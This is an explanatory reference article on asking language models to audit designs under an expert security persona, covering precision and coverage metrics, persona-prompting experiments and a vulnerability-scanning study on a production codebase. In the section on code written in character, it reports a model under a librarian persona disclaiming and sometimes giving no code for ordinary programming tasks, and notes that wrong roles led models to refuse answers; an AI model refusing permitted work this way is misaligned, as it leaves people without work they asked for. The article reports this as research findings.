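# Expert-persona audits: asking a language model to review a design as a security expert, and how reliable the result is

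## What a persona audit is and how its reliability is measured

People who build software with a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, often ask the model to check the result too. Many first give it a role, such as "You are a senior security researcher", and then ask what is wrong with the design. An instruction to answer as a particular kind of expert is called an expert persona. In a persona audit, a model with an expert persona lists the flaws or risks of a design. Researchers compare this with a plain prompt, which is the same request without the role, to see how the role changes the answers.

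The design may be program code, a system architecture, a protocol or a written plan. A design is "generated" if a language model produced all or part of it. Most of the measurements come from software security, where people counted missed flaws and false alarms long before language models could read code. Applying them to something like a business plan takes some care, because people can often test an attack on code by running it.

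Anyone who relies on a persona audit needs to know how many of the real flaws it finds, how many of its findings are false, and whether it can replace human red-teaming. In red-teaming, people attack or probe a system as an adversary would, to find what can go wrong.

### One request and its parts

Suppose a developer asks a model to design a small web service that lets users log in and upload files, and keeps their records in a database. The model returns a design with a database layout, a login procedure and a folder for the uploads. The developer then writes, "You are a security red-teamer. Tell me what is wrong with this design." The model might answer that the upload page accepts any type of file, that the login allows unlimited password guesses, and that a logged-in user can open someone else's record by changing a number in the web address.

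Each of these entries is called a finding, which means one flaw or risk that an audit reports, whether or not it is real. OpenSSF (2026), an open-source software security foundation, uses the term similarly in announcing its guide for developers. It advises them to confirm findings in a separate step, because an AI agent that searches and confirms at the same time often dismisses real vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can exploit).

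The developer's request consists of a role and a task. Prompts in professional use usually have more parts.

| Part of the prompt | What it might contain for the web service |
|---|---|
| Role | "You are a security red-teamer" |
| Task | List the flaws in this design that an attacker could use |
| System description | Who the users are, what each may see, where uploads go |
| Checklist of flaw types | Database injection, missing permission checks, unsafe uploads |
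| Severity scale | Critical for full access without a password, medium for a minor leak |
| Guidance on false positives | Skip a database query if the library already keeps commands and data apart |
| Output format | Component, flaw, attack scenario, severity |

The role is often the shortest part of the prompt. Anthropic's *Automate security reviews with Claude Code* announced a ready-made audit, a command that reviews a programmer's pending changes. Its prompt states the role, a senior security engineer, in half a sentence. According to nikiforovall.blog (2026), about 47% of the prompt's 10,708 characters are for filtering out false positives, and only about a fifth describe the security problems to look for. Other prompts give more space to the system under review. *Leveling Up Secure Code Reviews with Claude Code* (2026), from the security consultancy SpecterOps, recommends combining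 an attacker's mindset with a description of the application, its types of user, its security boundaries and its rules about who may do what.

A persona's effect is hard to isolate when the prompt also contains other instructions. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, compared a few plain sentences asking for security vulnerabilities with a much longer prompt. The long prompt opens by calling the model a world-class security researcher, but it also adds a severity scale, a table of about 27 flaw categories, guidance on false positives and a list of ways around login checks. If the long prompt does better, that comparison alone doesn't show which part was responsible. There is reason to doubt that it was the role, since role labels alone do little for accuracy on factual questions, and Wheeler (2026), in *AI, Software Development, Security, Tips,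 and the Future (Part 2)*, advises programmers not to rely on "you are a security expert". Wheeler's own example of a decent prompt doesn't assign a role. It includes a file name and line number, a question about one specific flaw, a request for a justification with line numbers, and a fact about the data on that line that the model might otherwise get wrong.

The prompt is usually part of a harness, the set of prompts, tools, supplied context and checking steps that together turn a model into an auditor. In Anthropic's command, one step proposes findings, and a separate step examines each one and gives it a confidence score from 1 to 10. The report leaves out findings that score below 8. This makes the report cleaner, but as nikiforovall.blog points out, it also excludes a real flaw that scores 7.

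### Scoring the findings

To score an audit, an evaluator needs a reference set, a list of flaws to compare the findings with. A finding that matches a real flaw is a true positive (TP), and one that doesn't is a false positive (FP). A real flaw the audit missed is a false negative (FN), and a sound component it didn't flag is a true negative (TN).

Delaitre, Black and colleagues (2023), in *SATE VI Report*, a test of conventional code-checking tools by the US standards agency NIST, use two ratios that apply to language models unchanged:

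precision = TP ÷ (TP + FP)

coverage = TP ÷ (TP + FN)

Precision is the share of an audit's findings that are real. Coverage, which most of the literature calls recall, is the share of the known real flaws that the audit finds. If a web service has ten known flaws and an audit reports eight findings, six of them real, its precision is 75% and its coverage is 60%.

Coverage and precision are each easy to inflate on their own. An audit can get perfect coverage by flagging every component, or perfect precision by reporting only one obvious flaw. The choice of test can also inflate a score. In *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026), every function in the test subset was flawed, so false positives were impossible and precision had to be 100%.

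Both ratios also depend on what counts as a flaw. Galea Curmi and Wilde's long prompt classifies missing rate limits as a medium-severity vulnerability, while Anthropic's prompt tells the model to leave rate limiting out. Reporting the login that allows unlimited password guesses is therefore a correct finding in one audit and a false positive in the other. An evaluator who compares their scores without first agreeing on what counts as a flaw is largely comparing the audits' definitions.

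Often nobody can sort every finding into real and false. For such cases this reference uses the false-report rate, the share of reported findings that review rejects or cannot confirm. The formula of Galea Curmi and Wilde is

false-report rate = (FP + U + B) ÷ (TP + FP + U + B)

where U counts the findings that stay uncertain and B those for which something blocked the proof of concept, a working demonstration that a reported flaw is real. Imagine that reviewers receive 32 findings, confirm 14, reject 10 and cannot settle the other 8. The false-report rate is 18 out of 32, or 56%. Precision could be anything from 44%, if all eight unsettled findings are false, to 69%, if all eight are real. Deciding which findings are real and how serious they are is triage, and it is where most of the human labour goes.

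In that study, each model reviewed its own findings and discarded those it judged false, so the false-report rate covers only the findings it kept. A stricter review can lower this rate even if the initial search is no better.

The false-positive rate, FP ÷ (FP + TN), is a more traditional measure and is the share of sound components that an auditor wrongly flags. Calculating it requires a count of everything that could have been wrong but wasn't, which isn't available for a live codebase.

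Papers use the names of these measures inconsistently, so a reader has to check the formula each time. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, collected definitions of "false alarm rate" from research on intrusion detection, the automatic spotting of attacks on a network. Some papers define it as FP ÷ (FP + TN), others as FP ÷ (TP + FP), and several as FN ÷ (FN + TP), which is the share of attacks missed. The same problem occurs in work on language models. Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025) reports a "true positive rate" of 14% for one coding agent on eleven web applications, meaning that 14% of the agent's findings held up. The standard name for that measure is precision, while "true positive rate" normally means the share of the existing flaws that the agent found.

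### Why coverage is hard to know

For precision, somebody has to check the findings. For coverage, somebody has to know everything that is wrong with the system, and for a real system nobody does. Delaitre, Stivalet and colleagues, in *Evaluating Bug Finders*, an earlier NIST paper, simply mark recall as not computable on production software. (They use the word "coverage" for something else, the range of flaw types a tool can detect.)

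Ideally, a test would have realistic code, enough flaws for statistics and a complete record of where the flaws are. No such test exists, though it is easy to get two of the three properties together. Production software has realistic code and enough flaws, but no complete record of them. Publicly reported vulnerabilities are in real code at known locations, but any one program has only a few. Small artificial programs with planted flaws exist by the tens of thousands and have good records, but they are much simpler than the software companies run. NIST tried to get all three properties by planting flaws in real software, but in the 2023 report, Delaitre and colleagues found that tools detected the planted flaws at a different rate from the ones already there.

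Another approach is to pool the confirmed findings of many audits and score each audit against the pool. The pool omits any flaw that every auditor missed, so coverage measured this way is at best an upper limit. Galea Curmi and Wilde ran each of 24 combinations of model and software twice on one codebase and confirmed 776 distinct defects, including both security flaws and ordinary bugs. The study's other experiments and checks then confirmed 65 more.

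Pools may also over-represent easy flaws. Delaitre and colleagues describe Kupsch and Miller's comparison of code-checking tools with an in-depth manual assessment. The tools found simple programming errors but none of the vulnerabilities that required a deep understanding of the code or design. Those tools were far cruder than current models, but a reference list made from what automatic auditors catch will still overstate the share of flaws they find.

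Reliability is even harder to measure when a generated design exists only on paper, because it has no history of reported vulnerabilities and no working system to attack. The reference set is then usually a list of the problems a few experts thought of, and a correct finding that they missed may be counted as a false positive. The incomplete list therefore distorts the measurement of precision as well as coverage.

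When code exists, evaluators can at least estimate precision by sampling. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) sampled up to 300 reports per tool and project, 6,442 in all, and had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, judge them. Codex can judge more reports than any team of reviewers could, but its mistakes affect the estimate, and the margin of error from sampling does not account for them.

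### The same auditor on a better design

Precision looks like a property of the auditor. To a large extent it is a property of the design.

In a hypothetical system of 200 components, 20 are flawed. An audit flags 70% of the flawed components and 10% of the sound ones. The team repairs the system until 4 flawed components remain, then repeats the audit, which flags flawed and sound components at the same rates as before.

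| | First audit | Later audit |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed components | 20 | 4 |
| Sound components | 180 | 196 |
| True findings (70% of flawed) | 14 | 2.8 |
| False findings (10% of sound) | 18 | 19.6 |
| Precision | 44% | 12.5% |
| Coverage | 70% | 70% |

(The decimals are averages over many such audits.) The auditor has not got worse. In the first round a developer finds a real flaw in nearly every second report, and in the later round in one of eight. In general, if *p* is the share of components with a flaw, *c* the coverage and *f* the share of sound components that the audit wrongly flags,

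precision = *c* × *p* ÷ (*c* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)).

As *p* shrinks, false findings from the many sound components come to far outnumber the true ones. With 4 flaws left, the audit would have to flag only about 1.4% of sound components, instead of 10%, for a finding to be as likely true as false again.

Results would probably be worse with real repairs than in the example. The flaws that survive several rounds are likely to be the ones this auditor has trouble finding, so coverage would fall too. But a team that keeps a list of rejected findings can suppress them when the auditor reports them again.

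Published precision scores depend on how common flaws are in the test set. NIST's artificial tests pair every flawed program with a sound version, but Delaitre and colleagues caution in the 2023 report that flawed places are much rarer in practice. On 100 flawed and 100 sound components, the auditor in the example would have a precision of 87.5%. An auditor that flagged every component would have a precision of 50% on that set and 2% on the repaired system.

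Security researchers call this problem the base-rate fallacy, after Stefan Axelsson's 2000 paper on intrusion detection. Erbacher calculates that, at one organisation's traffic of 2.5 terabytes a day, a tool that raises a false alarm on 0.37% of data packets produces some 443,000 false alarms an hour. If an analyst can check 12 an hour, the tool needs almost 37,000 analysts on every shift. A design review covers hundreds of components instead of millions of packets, so the number of false alarms is manageable, but a rate that sounds low can still produce enough of them to hide the few findings that matter.

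### What human red-teaming involves

Red-teamers first agree with the system's owner what they may and may not attack. Then they map the system, try possible ways in and pursue any that work. On the web service, a tester might upload a program disguised as a photograph, discover that the server runs it, read the database password from a settings file and copy the table of users. Each step depends on what the previous one revealed. The team's report describes the route and includes evidence that it worked. If the agreement allows it, the team may also attack targets that no design document mentions, such as an employee who resets passwords over the phone or a forgotten test server.

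In a persona audit of a design, the model works from a description. Galea Curmi and Wilde note that a model given only source code tends to rate flaws too high because it cannot see protections elsewhere, such as a login system or network rules in front of the application. A model can also rate flaws too low if the design promises a protection that the running system lacks. Reviewing a description and attacking a system are now less distinct, since AI agents can carry out attacks themselves and human testers use models as assistants. The SpecterOps prompt, for example, is for red-team operators who question the model as they work.

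Whether a persona audit can replace a red team depends on what the owner wants from it. If the owner wants a list of flaws to fix, the two can compete on coverage, precision and cost. The owner may also want some reason for confidence when no flaws are found. A red team's coverage is unknown too, but a red team that finds nothing still provides a record of what people tried against the running system. When a persona audit finds nothing, the design may be sound, or another run would have found something, since audits of the same code differ widely.

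## Experiments on whether an expert role makes answers more accurate

If a one-sentence expert role made a model more accurate, every audit prompt should have one. Most experiments have tested the effect of a role on exam questions, which are easy to score with an answer key. A few have covered open-ended answers and code.

### Questions with one correct answer

Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) ran the first large test, in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*. They put 162 roles, 112 of them occupations, into prompts for open models from four families and asked 2,410 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark that ranges from law to computer science. No role did significantly better than asking the question without a role, and some did worse. Roles that matched the subject beat roles that didn't, but only slightly. Picking the best role for each question afterwards raised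 accuracy considerably, but this is weak evidence of expertise, since at least one of 162 roles will often get a four-option question right by chance. Methods for picking the role in advance often did no better than picking at random.

In *Playing Pretend*, a Wharton School study, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested six models on harder questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MMLU-Pro, a more difficult version of MMLU. They asked every question 25 times under each prompt because a model's answer can change between runs. Telling a model that it was a physics expert made no significant difference to its accuracy on physics problems, except with Gemini 2.0 Flash, which improved. On law questions, models told they were physics experts did about as well as models given no expert role, and sometimes worse. Roles with little knowledge, such as a layperson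 or a toddler, often lowered accuracy. Models given the wrong specialist role also sometimes refused to answer, which affected the results.

The most favourable results for expert roles are in Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, who ran nine open models on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. For each role and task they calculated

advantage = accuracy with the role − accuracy without it.

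Depending on the model and the kind of expert role, the advantage was positive or statistically indistinguishable from zero in 78% to 100% of tasks. This count is generous because it includes tasks where the role had no detectable effect. In the best case, Llama-3.1-70B improved on 37% of tasks and got worse on none. In one of the worst cases, Gemma-2-27B improved on 11% of tasks and got worse on 22%.

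Giving the model one fixed role per task, such as "expert in biology", produced no significant average gain in accuracy. Accuracy did improve significantly when another model wrote a role for each question, especially a narrow one such as "expert in Minoan civilization". But a role like that also tells the model what the question is about, so the gain may come from this hint rather than from the claim to be an expert, and the experiment can't separate the two.

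Luz de Araujo and colleagues also gave the models irrelevant details, either one of twelve first names or one of six favourite colours. They measured robustness as the lowest advantage among the names or among the colours, so a model that ignores the details scores zero. Depending on the model and the kind of detail, accuracy changed significantly on 14% to 59% of tasks, and the largest drops were almost 30 percentage points. Taking the worst of twelve names exaggerates the effect of one arbitrary name, but these details also lowered accuracy on average. If a favourite colour can change a score, a change of a few points after adding "You are a senior security researcher" doesn't show that the seniority or the security expertise caused it. Instructing models to disregard irrelevant details helped only the largest models, those with 70 billion parameters or more.

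Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, argue that earlier studies disagreed because roles help with some tasks and harm others. On MMLU, accuracy fell from 71.6% to 68.0% with a minimal expert role and to 66.3% with a long description of the expert. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended tasks that another model scores out of 10, expert roles raised scores by 0.65 points for extracting information from a text and lowered them by 0.65 for coding. One of their examples asks for the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. Without a role, the model correctly answered 35/36. As a mathematics expert, it counted nine outcomes below 3, although there is only one.

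According to Hu and colleagues, roles interfere with knowledge that a model acquired in pretraining, its first long phase of learning from text, but strengthen habits from later training, such as following a format, adopting a tone or refusing harmful requests. They used this distinction to build PRISM, an add-on that learns when to answer as an expert would and otherwise leaves the model alone. On one model, PRISM switched on for about 6% of MMLU questions and about three quarters of safety prompts, and MMLU accuracy did not change.

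The evidence for harm is weaker than the title suggests. On Qwen2.5-7B, the coding score fell from 7.40 to 6.75, but the two ranges overlap, with reported margins of ±0.58 and ±1.0. On the social science questions in MMLU, expert prompts took Llama-3.1-8B from 77.3% to 21.8%. A model that had only lost knowledge would still score about 25% by guessing among the four options, so the role probably disrupted how the model gave its answers. The models tested were also small, mostly 7 or 8 billion parameters, and far weaker than the ones people now use for audits.

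### Open-ended answers

An audit is more like answering an open-ended question than taking an exam. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,140 open-ended questions for 38 expert roles, including software architect and cybersecurity analyst. GPT-4o mini answered each question without a role, with a general expert role, and with more detailed roles that a retrieval system picked to suit the question. Claude Haiku 4.5 then scored the answers on six qualities without being shown which prompt had produced them.

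| Score out of 5 | No role | General expert role | Role picked for the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.054 | 4.052 | 4.005 |
| Depth of expertise | 3.638 | 3.823 | 3.923 |
| Clarity | 4.896 | 4.716 | 4.550 |
| Average of all six | 4.390 | 4.373 | 4.382 |

(The last column shows the better of two retrieval methods.) The averages are nearly the same, but answers with a role had more depth and were harder to read, while accuracy stayed flat or dipped slightly. On requests for advice, the picked role scored slightly higher than no role, at 4.403 against 4.376. On requests for an explanation, it scored lower by a wider margin, at 4.319 against 4.435. A security review might benefit from the role because it is a kind of advice about risk, but the plain prompt had the best average on technology questions. The depth scores may also be inflated, because the picked roles made answers substantially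 longer, and Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that a model acting as judge may reward length and professional vocabulary.

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, used newer models and adjusted for answer length. They took tasks that real users had given to chatbots along with a role, and ran each task with and without the role on eight models. The role raised expert depth by nearly 20 points on a 100-point scale in the four Qwen3.5 models and by 8 in GPT-5.4, but didn't raise it in Claude Sonnet 4.6. The gain across the models remained after the adjustment for length, and human raters agreed well with the judge model on expert depth. It is unclear whether the answers became more correct, because the measured effect was positive with some judge models and negative with others.

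In one of their examples, a user wants code for predicting sepsis in patients with brain and spinal injuries. The plain prompt produced a standard data-science procedure. Adding "as a data scientist" produced an answer that addressed how few patients in the data had sepsis. It also included a warning that the large volumes of fluid usually given for sepsis can be dangerous after a brain injury, which is the kind of point one would hope to get from an expert reviewer.

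In all eight models, adding a role reduced compliance with exact instructions, such as a word limit or a forbidden word, by 17 to 30 points. A program checked compliance, so this result doesn't depend on a judge's taste. Answers with a role also tended to contain more unsupported specifics, most often statistics and names of institutions, largely because they were longer. If the same happens in audits, a persona could make the model less likely to follow instructions that keep unwanted findings out of a report, such as "skip missing rate limits", and could add convincing details to findings that are wrong. None of these studies measured either effect in an audit.

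### Code written in character

*The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (Salomon, Israel and colleagues, 2026) tested longer biographies in place of job titles. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each worked on 12 programming tasks, five times under each of four prompts, for a total of 480 answers. One prompt had no persona. The other three described Maya, a thorough engineer; Ron, an engineer who likes short code; and Linnea, a research librarian. The researchers registered their hypotheses and decision rules before collecting the data.

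No persona improved correctness, measured as the share of test cases the code passed, but the plain prompt already scored 0.92 with Opus and 0.97 with GPT-5.5, which left little room for improvement. In the clearest planned result, the personas affected the length of the two models' answers differently. The Ron persona shortened the text of Opus's answers by 30%, and the Maya persona lengthened it by 16%. But Ron's biography mentions that his code is usually shorter than his teammates', so Opus may just have taken that as an instruction.

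The Linnea persona was a control, with a biography of similar length that contained no engineering. Under this persona, Opus's correctness fell to 0.67. Of its 60 answers, 55 included a disclaimer such as that it was a librarian and not a programmer, and 12 contained no code. GPT-5.5 gave no such disclaimers, included code in every answer, and scored 0.95. The researchers counted the disclaimers only after noticing them, and the difference in correctness between the models is no longer significant in a stricter analysis that allows for the small number of tasks. Linnea's biography contains no instruction to decline, so Opus inferred this behavior from the character.

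### What a role can and cannot change

A role adds no facts about the subject unless the prompt includes them. The sentence "You are a cryptographer" contains no cryptography and doesn't change the model's parameters. But a role can affect how much of its knowledge a model uses. *Playing Pretend* fits this well, because acting as a toddler can suppress knowledge, while acting as a physicist can't create it. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) reports that a role can also increase accuracy. LLaMA 3.1 8B gained between 8.1 and 12.8 points on cultural questions under each of ten personas, with the largest gain under a professor persona. The personas can't have taught the model anything about the Igbo, so it must have been using less of its knowledge under the plain prompt. Two other models lost accuracy, and frontier models moved by at most 0.8 points.

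The evidence is strongest for changes in tone. Xiao et al. and Ji et al. both found changes in vocabulary, structure and detail, though they used different questions and models.

For audits, the most important possible effect of a persona is on the model's attention, meaning which parts of a design it examines and which dangers it considers. The sepsis example suggests that a persona can shift this attention, but it is only one example. Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, studied how personas affect answers inside small models. They ran the same exam question with two personas that differed in one word, such as "good student" and "bad student", and chose cases where only the first persona led to the right answer. Then they copied the internal activity of one component from the first run into the second and checked whether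 the right answer became more likely. Copying activity from early layers, which build up a representation of the persona word, had a large effect, as did copying it from middle layers, which pass information between words. So a persona affects how the model reaches an answer as well as how it words it. But the main model had only a billion parameters, the personas were students rather than experts, and "attention" in such a network means the weighting of words. It is still conjecture that a security role directs a model to the parts of a design where the flaws are.

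At least in grading, it is easier to show that a prompt makes a model stricter than that it makes the model more accurate. Song, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, had six models grade Korean essays from 1 to 5. The average score was 3.49 from people, 3.35 from a neutral model judge and 2.73 from a strict one. The strict judge's scores were further from the human ones, but it ranked the essays about as well as the neutral judge, with correlations to the human ranking of 0.499 and 0.504. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) reports a similar result for reviews of scientific papers, where a strict prompt cut the mean score from 6.3 to 4.9 but left the ranking of the papers broadly stable.

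If audits work like grading, a "hostile reviewer" role makes the model report more flaws without making it better at telling real flaws from sound components. Suppose that, in the earlier system with 20 flawed and 180 sound components, a harsher role raises the share of flawed components flagged from 70% to 80% and the share of sound ones flagged from 10% to 20% (these percentages are invented). The audit then finds 16 real flaws instead of 14, but it also reports 36 false ones instead of 18, so precision drops from 44% to 31%. A team that fears missing flaws might accept the extra false reports, though it could probably get the same result by asking for a longer list.

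A role can also change whether a model answers. Hu and colleagues found that a "safety monitor" role raised the share of attacks that models refused on one benchmark from 53.2% to 70.9%. The effect of roles on refusals may shrink as models become more capable. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested personas defined by gender, race, religion or disability on 16 models, and found that these affected refusals of harmless requests less in the more capable models. None of these experiments tested whether a security role makes a model more willing to discuss attacks, which people sometimes hope it will.

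### From exam questions to audits

The exam results are good evidence against the idea that a model knows more when it plays an expert, which is one reason for using a persona. They are weaker evidence about audits. A multiple-choice question points to the problem and lists the possible answers, but in an audit the model has to find the problems itself. It can miss a flaw it would understand because it never considered that part of the design. A role that shifted the model's attention could therefore improve coverage in an audit without improving exam scores.

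The open-ended study by Xiao and colleagues suggests that an expert persona would produce fuller, more expert-sounding reports that are no more accurate. This is mildly discouraging for personas but not decisive, because the judge scored the quality of each answer without a list of flaws to compare it with. An answer could have gained depth by raising one more real risk or by saying more about the same ones.

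Tests on vulnerable code are closer to a security design review, but the ones that isolate the role are old. In *Prompt-Enhanced Software Vulnerability Detection Using ChatGPT* (2023), adding a role to a basic prompt raised accuracy on Java programs by about 5%, and the benefit depended on the programming language. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)* (2023) found no prompt that was best for every model. A "security expert" role worked best for Google's chat-bison, while codellama34b did best when the prompt just asked whether the code contained a particular vulnerability. Newer comparisons, such as Galea Curmi and Wilde's, tend to change several things along with the role.

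The prompts in *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues, 2026) distinguish some of the possible explanations, though they don't isolate the role either. Six models searched four WordPress plugins, each with one known vulnerability, three times with each of five prompts. The shortest prompt was "Find vuln." plus ground rules that all five shared. Another added a role, a task and an objective. A longer version had a more detailed role and a four-step procedure. The other two repeated the prompts with roles but also named the type of vulnerability to look for.

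Making the role and procedure more elaborate had little effect. Naming the type of vulnerability helped overall, although MiniMax M2.5 did worst with the longer of the two prompts that named it. The comparison is limited because no model ever found the flaw in one plugin, and the three commercial models found the flaw in another with every prompt. For those models, only two plugins could show a difference between prompts. Neef and colleagues also checked the reports only for the known vulnerability, so the share of other findings that were correct is unknown.

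Even so, the result suggests that directing a model's attention helps, and that a job title is a vague way to do it. Telling a model to "look for SQL injection" (a way to smuggle commands into a database query) points it to a specific flaw, while telling it "You are a security expert" leaves it to work out what to look for. The hint in the experiment was always right, which a developer can't count on. Neef and colleagues suggest repeating the prompt with each of the most common and dangerous types of vulnerability, so an audit would need several runs.

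## A security-researcher prompt tested on a production codebase

The most helpful prompts in the WordPress experiment named one type of vulnerability. The long prompt Galea Curmi and Wilde tested lists about 27 types and opens with an expert role, so it is closer to the prompts people use for real audits. The task was also more realistic, because the models had to look for any flaw in a working program with no existing list of its flaws.

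The program, codenamed Conduit, is a gateway that passes requests from applications to various language model providers. The models may have seen its public code in training, but they couldn't recall its flaws from a vulnerability database because the flaws were not public at the time of the scans. Galea Curmi and Wilde withhold its real name because some of the flaws remain unpatched.

### From a source file to a confirmed flaw

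The scans ran on DeepSec, an open-source harness from the cloud company Vercel. It works in three main stages:

1. A pattern-matching program, with no language model involved, picks out files that are likely to contain vulnerabilities. On Conduit it picked about 150.
2. An AI agent investigates those files in batches, follows the code wherever it leads and reports findings, each with a severity.
3. The same model re-checks each finding in a new session and labels it as real, false, already fixed, uncertain or a duplicate.

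Vercel's *Introducing deepsec* describes two further steps, which identify the people responsible for each fix and turn the findings into work tickets. These steps don't affect what the audit finds.

Each model re-checked its own findings, and the researchers reviewed only those it judged real. Different models often describe the same mistake in different words, and one report may contain several mistakes, so the researchers split the reports into single claims and matched each claim to a root cause. A model from a different family then reviewed each new root cause against the source code. To count as confirmed, a new root cause also needed a proof of concept that worked in isolation. The final list, which includes ordinary bugs as well as security flaws, has 841 confirmed entries, 243 false and 7 uncertain.

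"Confirmed" means that the mistake is in the code and that somebody could trigger it on a local copy. Conduit's maintainers may still not consider it worth fixing, because they might accept the risk or already block the attack with protections outside the code. The same pipeline also led to officially registered vulnerabilities in two other open-source projects, Axios and python-multipart, which is some outside evidence that the method finds real problems.

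### The short prompt and the long one

The study's short prompt, A0, is a single paragraph that asks for security vulnerabilities, forbids running the code and excludes generated files. The long prompt, A1, begins by describing a "world-class security researcher" who thinks like an attacker. It also includes the severity scale, flaw table and other guidance described earlier, a warning that many of the selected files will be false alarms, a request to report ordinary bugs too, and notes on the program's web framework.

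Four models each ran twice with each prompt. GPT-5.5 was the strongest, Composer-2.5 is a cheaper model from the coding company Cursor, and GLM-5.1 and Gemma-4-31B have openly available weights. The table shows two-run averages and covers only security flaws.

| Model | Confirmed flaws, A0 → A1 | False-report rate, A0 → A1 | Cost per run, A0 → A1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0 → 86.5 | 10.0% → 6.5% | $99.70 → $108.20 |
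| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 → 91.5 | 18.4% → 11.2% | $6.40 → $19.90 |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 → 71.5 | 13.3% → 28.4% | $13.30 → $70.80 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.0 → 21.0 | 32.3% → 20.8% | $0.12 → $0.22 |

All four models found more flaws with the long prompt, but GPT-5.5's gain could easily be due to chance. It found 88 and 72 flaws in its two runs with the short prompt, a difference more than twice the average gain. For the other three models, even the weaker run with the long prompt beat the better run with the short one.

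The false-report rate fell for three models but more than doubled for GLM-5.1, despite the guidance on false positives. GLM-5.1 went from about 5 false or unsettled reports per run to about 28. A team using it would get 41 more real flaws but have to sort through about 24 more false or unsettled reports, which many teams would probably accept.

Each additional flaw cost an average of $1.31 to find with GPT-5.5, $1.40 with GLM-5.1, $0.71 with Composer-2.5 and about one cent with Gemma. These figures include the model's search and re-check but not the later review, and some are estimated from list prices.

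### Adding information about the program

Six further conditions kept the long prompt and added information about Conduit, such as its documentation or a call graph, which is a map of which functions call which. The study's main comparison is between the short prompt and the long prompt plus a call graph built by CodeQL, a code-analysis tool. The combination raised the yield, weighted by the severity of the flaws, by 86% for Gemma, 36% for GLM-5.1, 20% for Composer-2.5 and 2% for GPT-5.5. Galea Curmi and Wilde conclude that weaker models benefit more from a better harness.

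The individual conditions make the picture less clear.

| Model | Flaws, A0 | Flaws, A1 | Flaws, A1 plus information (six versions) | Cost of those six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0 | 86.5 | 77.5 to 91.0 | $107 to $120 |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 | 91.5 | 67.0 to 87.0 | $5 to $7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 | 71.5 | 31.5 to 42.0 | $13 to $24 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.0 | 21.0 | 17.0 to 25.5 | $0.25 to $0.65 |

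With GLM-5.1, each of the six additions removed most of the long prompt's benefit and cut the cost of a run by about two thirds or more. The same pattern appeared with Composer-2.5, but it was milder. Galea Curmi and Wilde suggest that unneeded context can dilute a prompt. That may be part of the explanation, but it would be strange for six quite different additions all to have such a large effect and also make the runs so much cheaper.

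Another possibility is that the runs with the long prompt alone differed in some way besides the prompt. They came from the study's benchmark of 24 configurations, while the runs for the other seven conditions came from a separate experiment. If the two sets differed in, for example, how long the agent kept working, that difference would explain part of the gains for GLM-5.1 and Composer-2.5. This is only a suspicion based on the published counts and costs. GPT-5.5 and Gemma don't show the anomaly, and their gains were 6.5 and 8 flaws.

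The added information did change what the models looked for. With a call graph, they reported fewer secrets leaking into log files and more cases of server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send requests to an address the attacker chooses. This is better evidence that a prompt can redirect a model's attention than the sepsis example in the persona experiments. But the call graph redirected the models by giving them facts about the program, which a role doesn't do.

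### An experiment that would isolate the role

A1 changes so much besides the role that comparing it with A0 can't isolate the role's effect, and Galea Curmi and Wilde say they have not isolated a single cause. The re-check prompt also opens with the same "world-class security researcher" role in every condition, so even the runs with the short prompt had an expert persona in one stage.

To isolate the role, one would need four prompts:

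| | Without the role | With the role |
|---|---|---|
| Short instructions | A0 | A0 plus the role |
| Long instructions | A1 minus the role | A1 |

The difference between the two cells in each row is the effect of the role. Both rows are needed because the role might help when the model has no other guidance but be redundant when the model is also given a table of 27 flaw types.

The role would have to be stated without further detail. In A1, the description of the researcher mentions a record of finding race conditions (errors that depend on the timing of events), ways around login checks and violations of trust boundaries. This amounts to a short checklist, so if the description helped, nobody could tell whether the expertise or the checklist was responsible. It would also be useful to test an irrelevant role of the same length, since even mentioning a favourite colour can change a model's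 scores. The re-check should use the same prompt, without a role, in every condition. The researchers should also save the findings from before the re-check, because the re-check could otherwise hide a change in the initial search.

The main obstacle is the number of runs needed. If GPT-5.5's results usually vary as much as they did here, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 6.5 flaws would require about 30 runs of each prompt, by a standard calculation. Comparing two prompts would then cost more than $6,000. Using a cheaper model would cost much less, but the result might not hold for a stronger one.

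### Older tests that come close

The closest thing to this experiment dates from 2023. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)* introduced a test called SecLLMHolmes, which includes 48 short handwritten programs, half of them flawed and half repaired. Three of its prompts asked whether the code contained a particular type of vulnerability. They differed only in the role. These are the numbers of correct answers out of 48:

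| Model | No role | "Helpful assistant" | "Security expert" |
|---|---|---|---|
| chat-bison | 22 | 23 | 22 |
| codechat-bison | 26 | 25 | 25 |
| codellama34b | 29 | 24 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 | 26 | 26 | 28 |
| GPT-4 | 27 | 30 | 28 |
| All five (of 240) | 130 | 128 | 127 |

The security-expert prompt did about as well as the helpful-assistant prompt and slightly worse than a prompt with no role. However, guessing would score 24 out of 48, so these models could hardly do the task and had little ability for a role to bring out.

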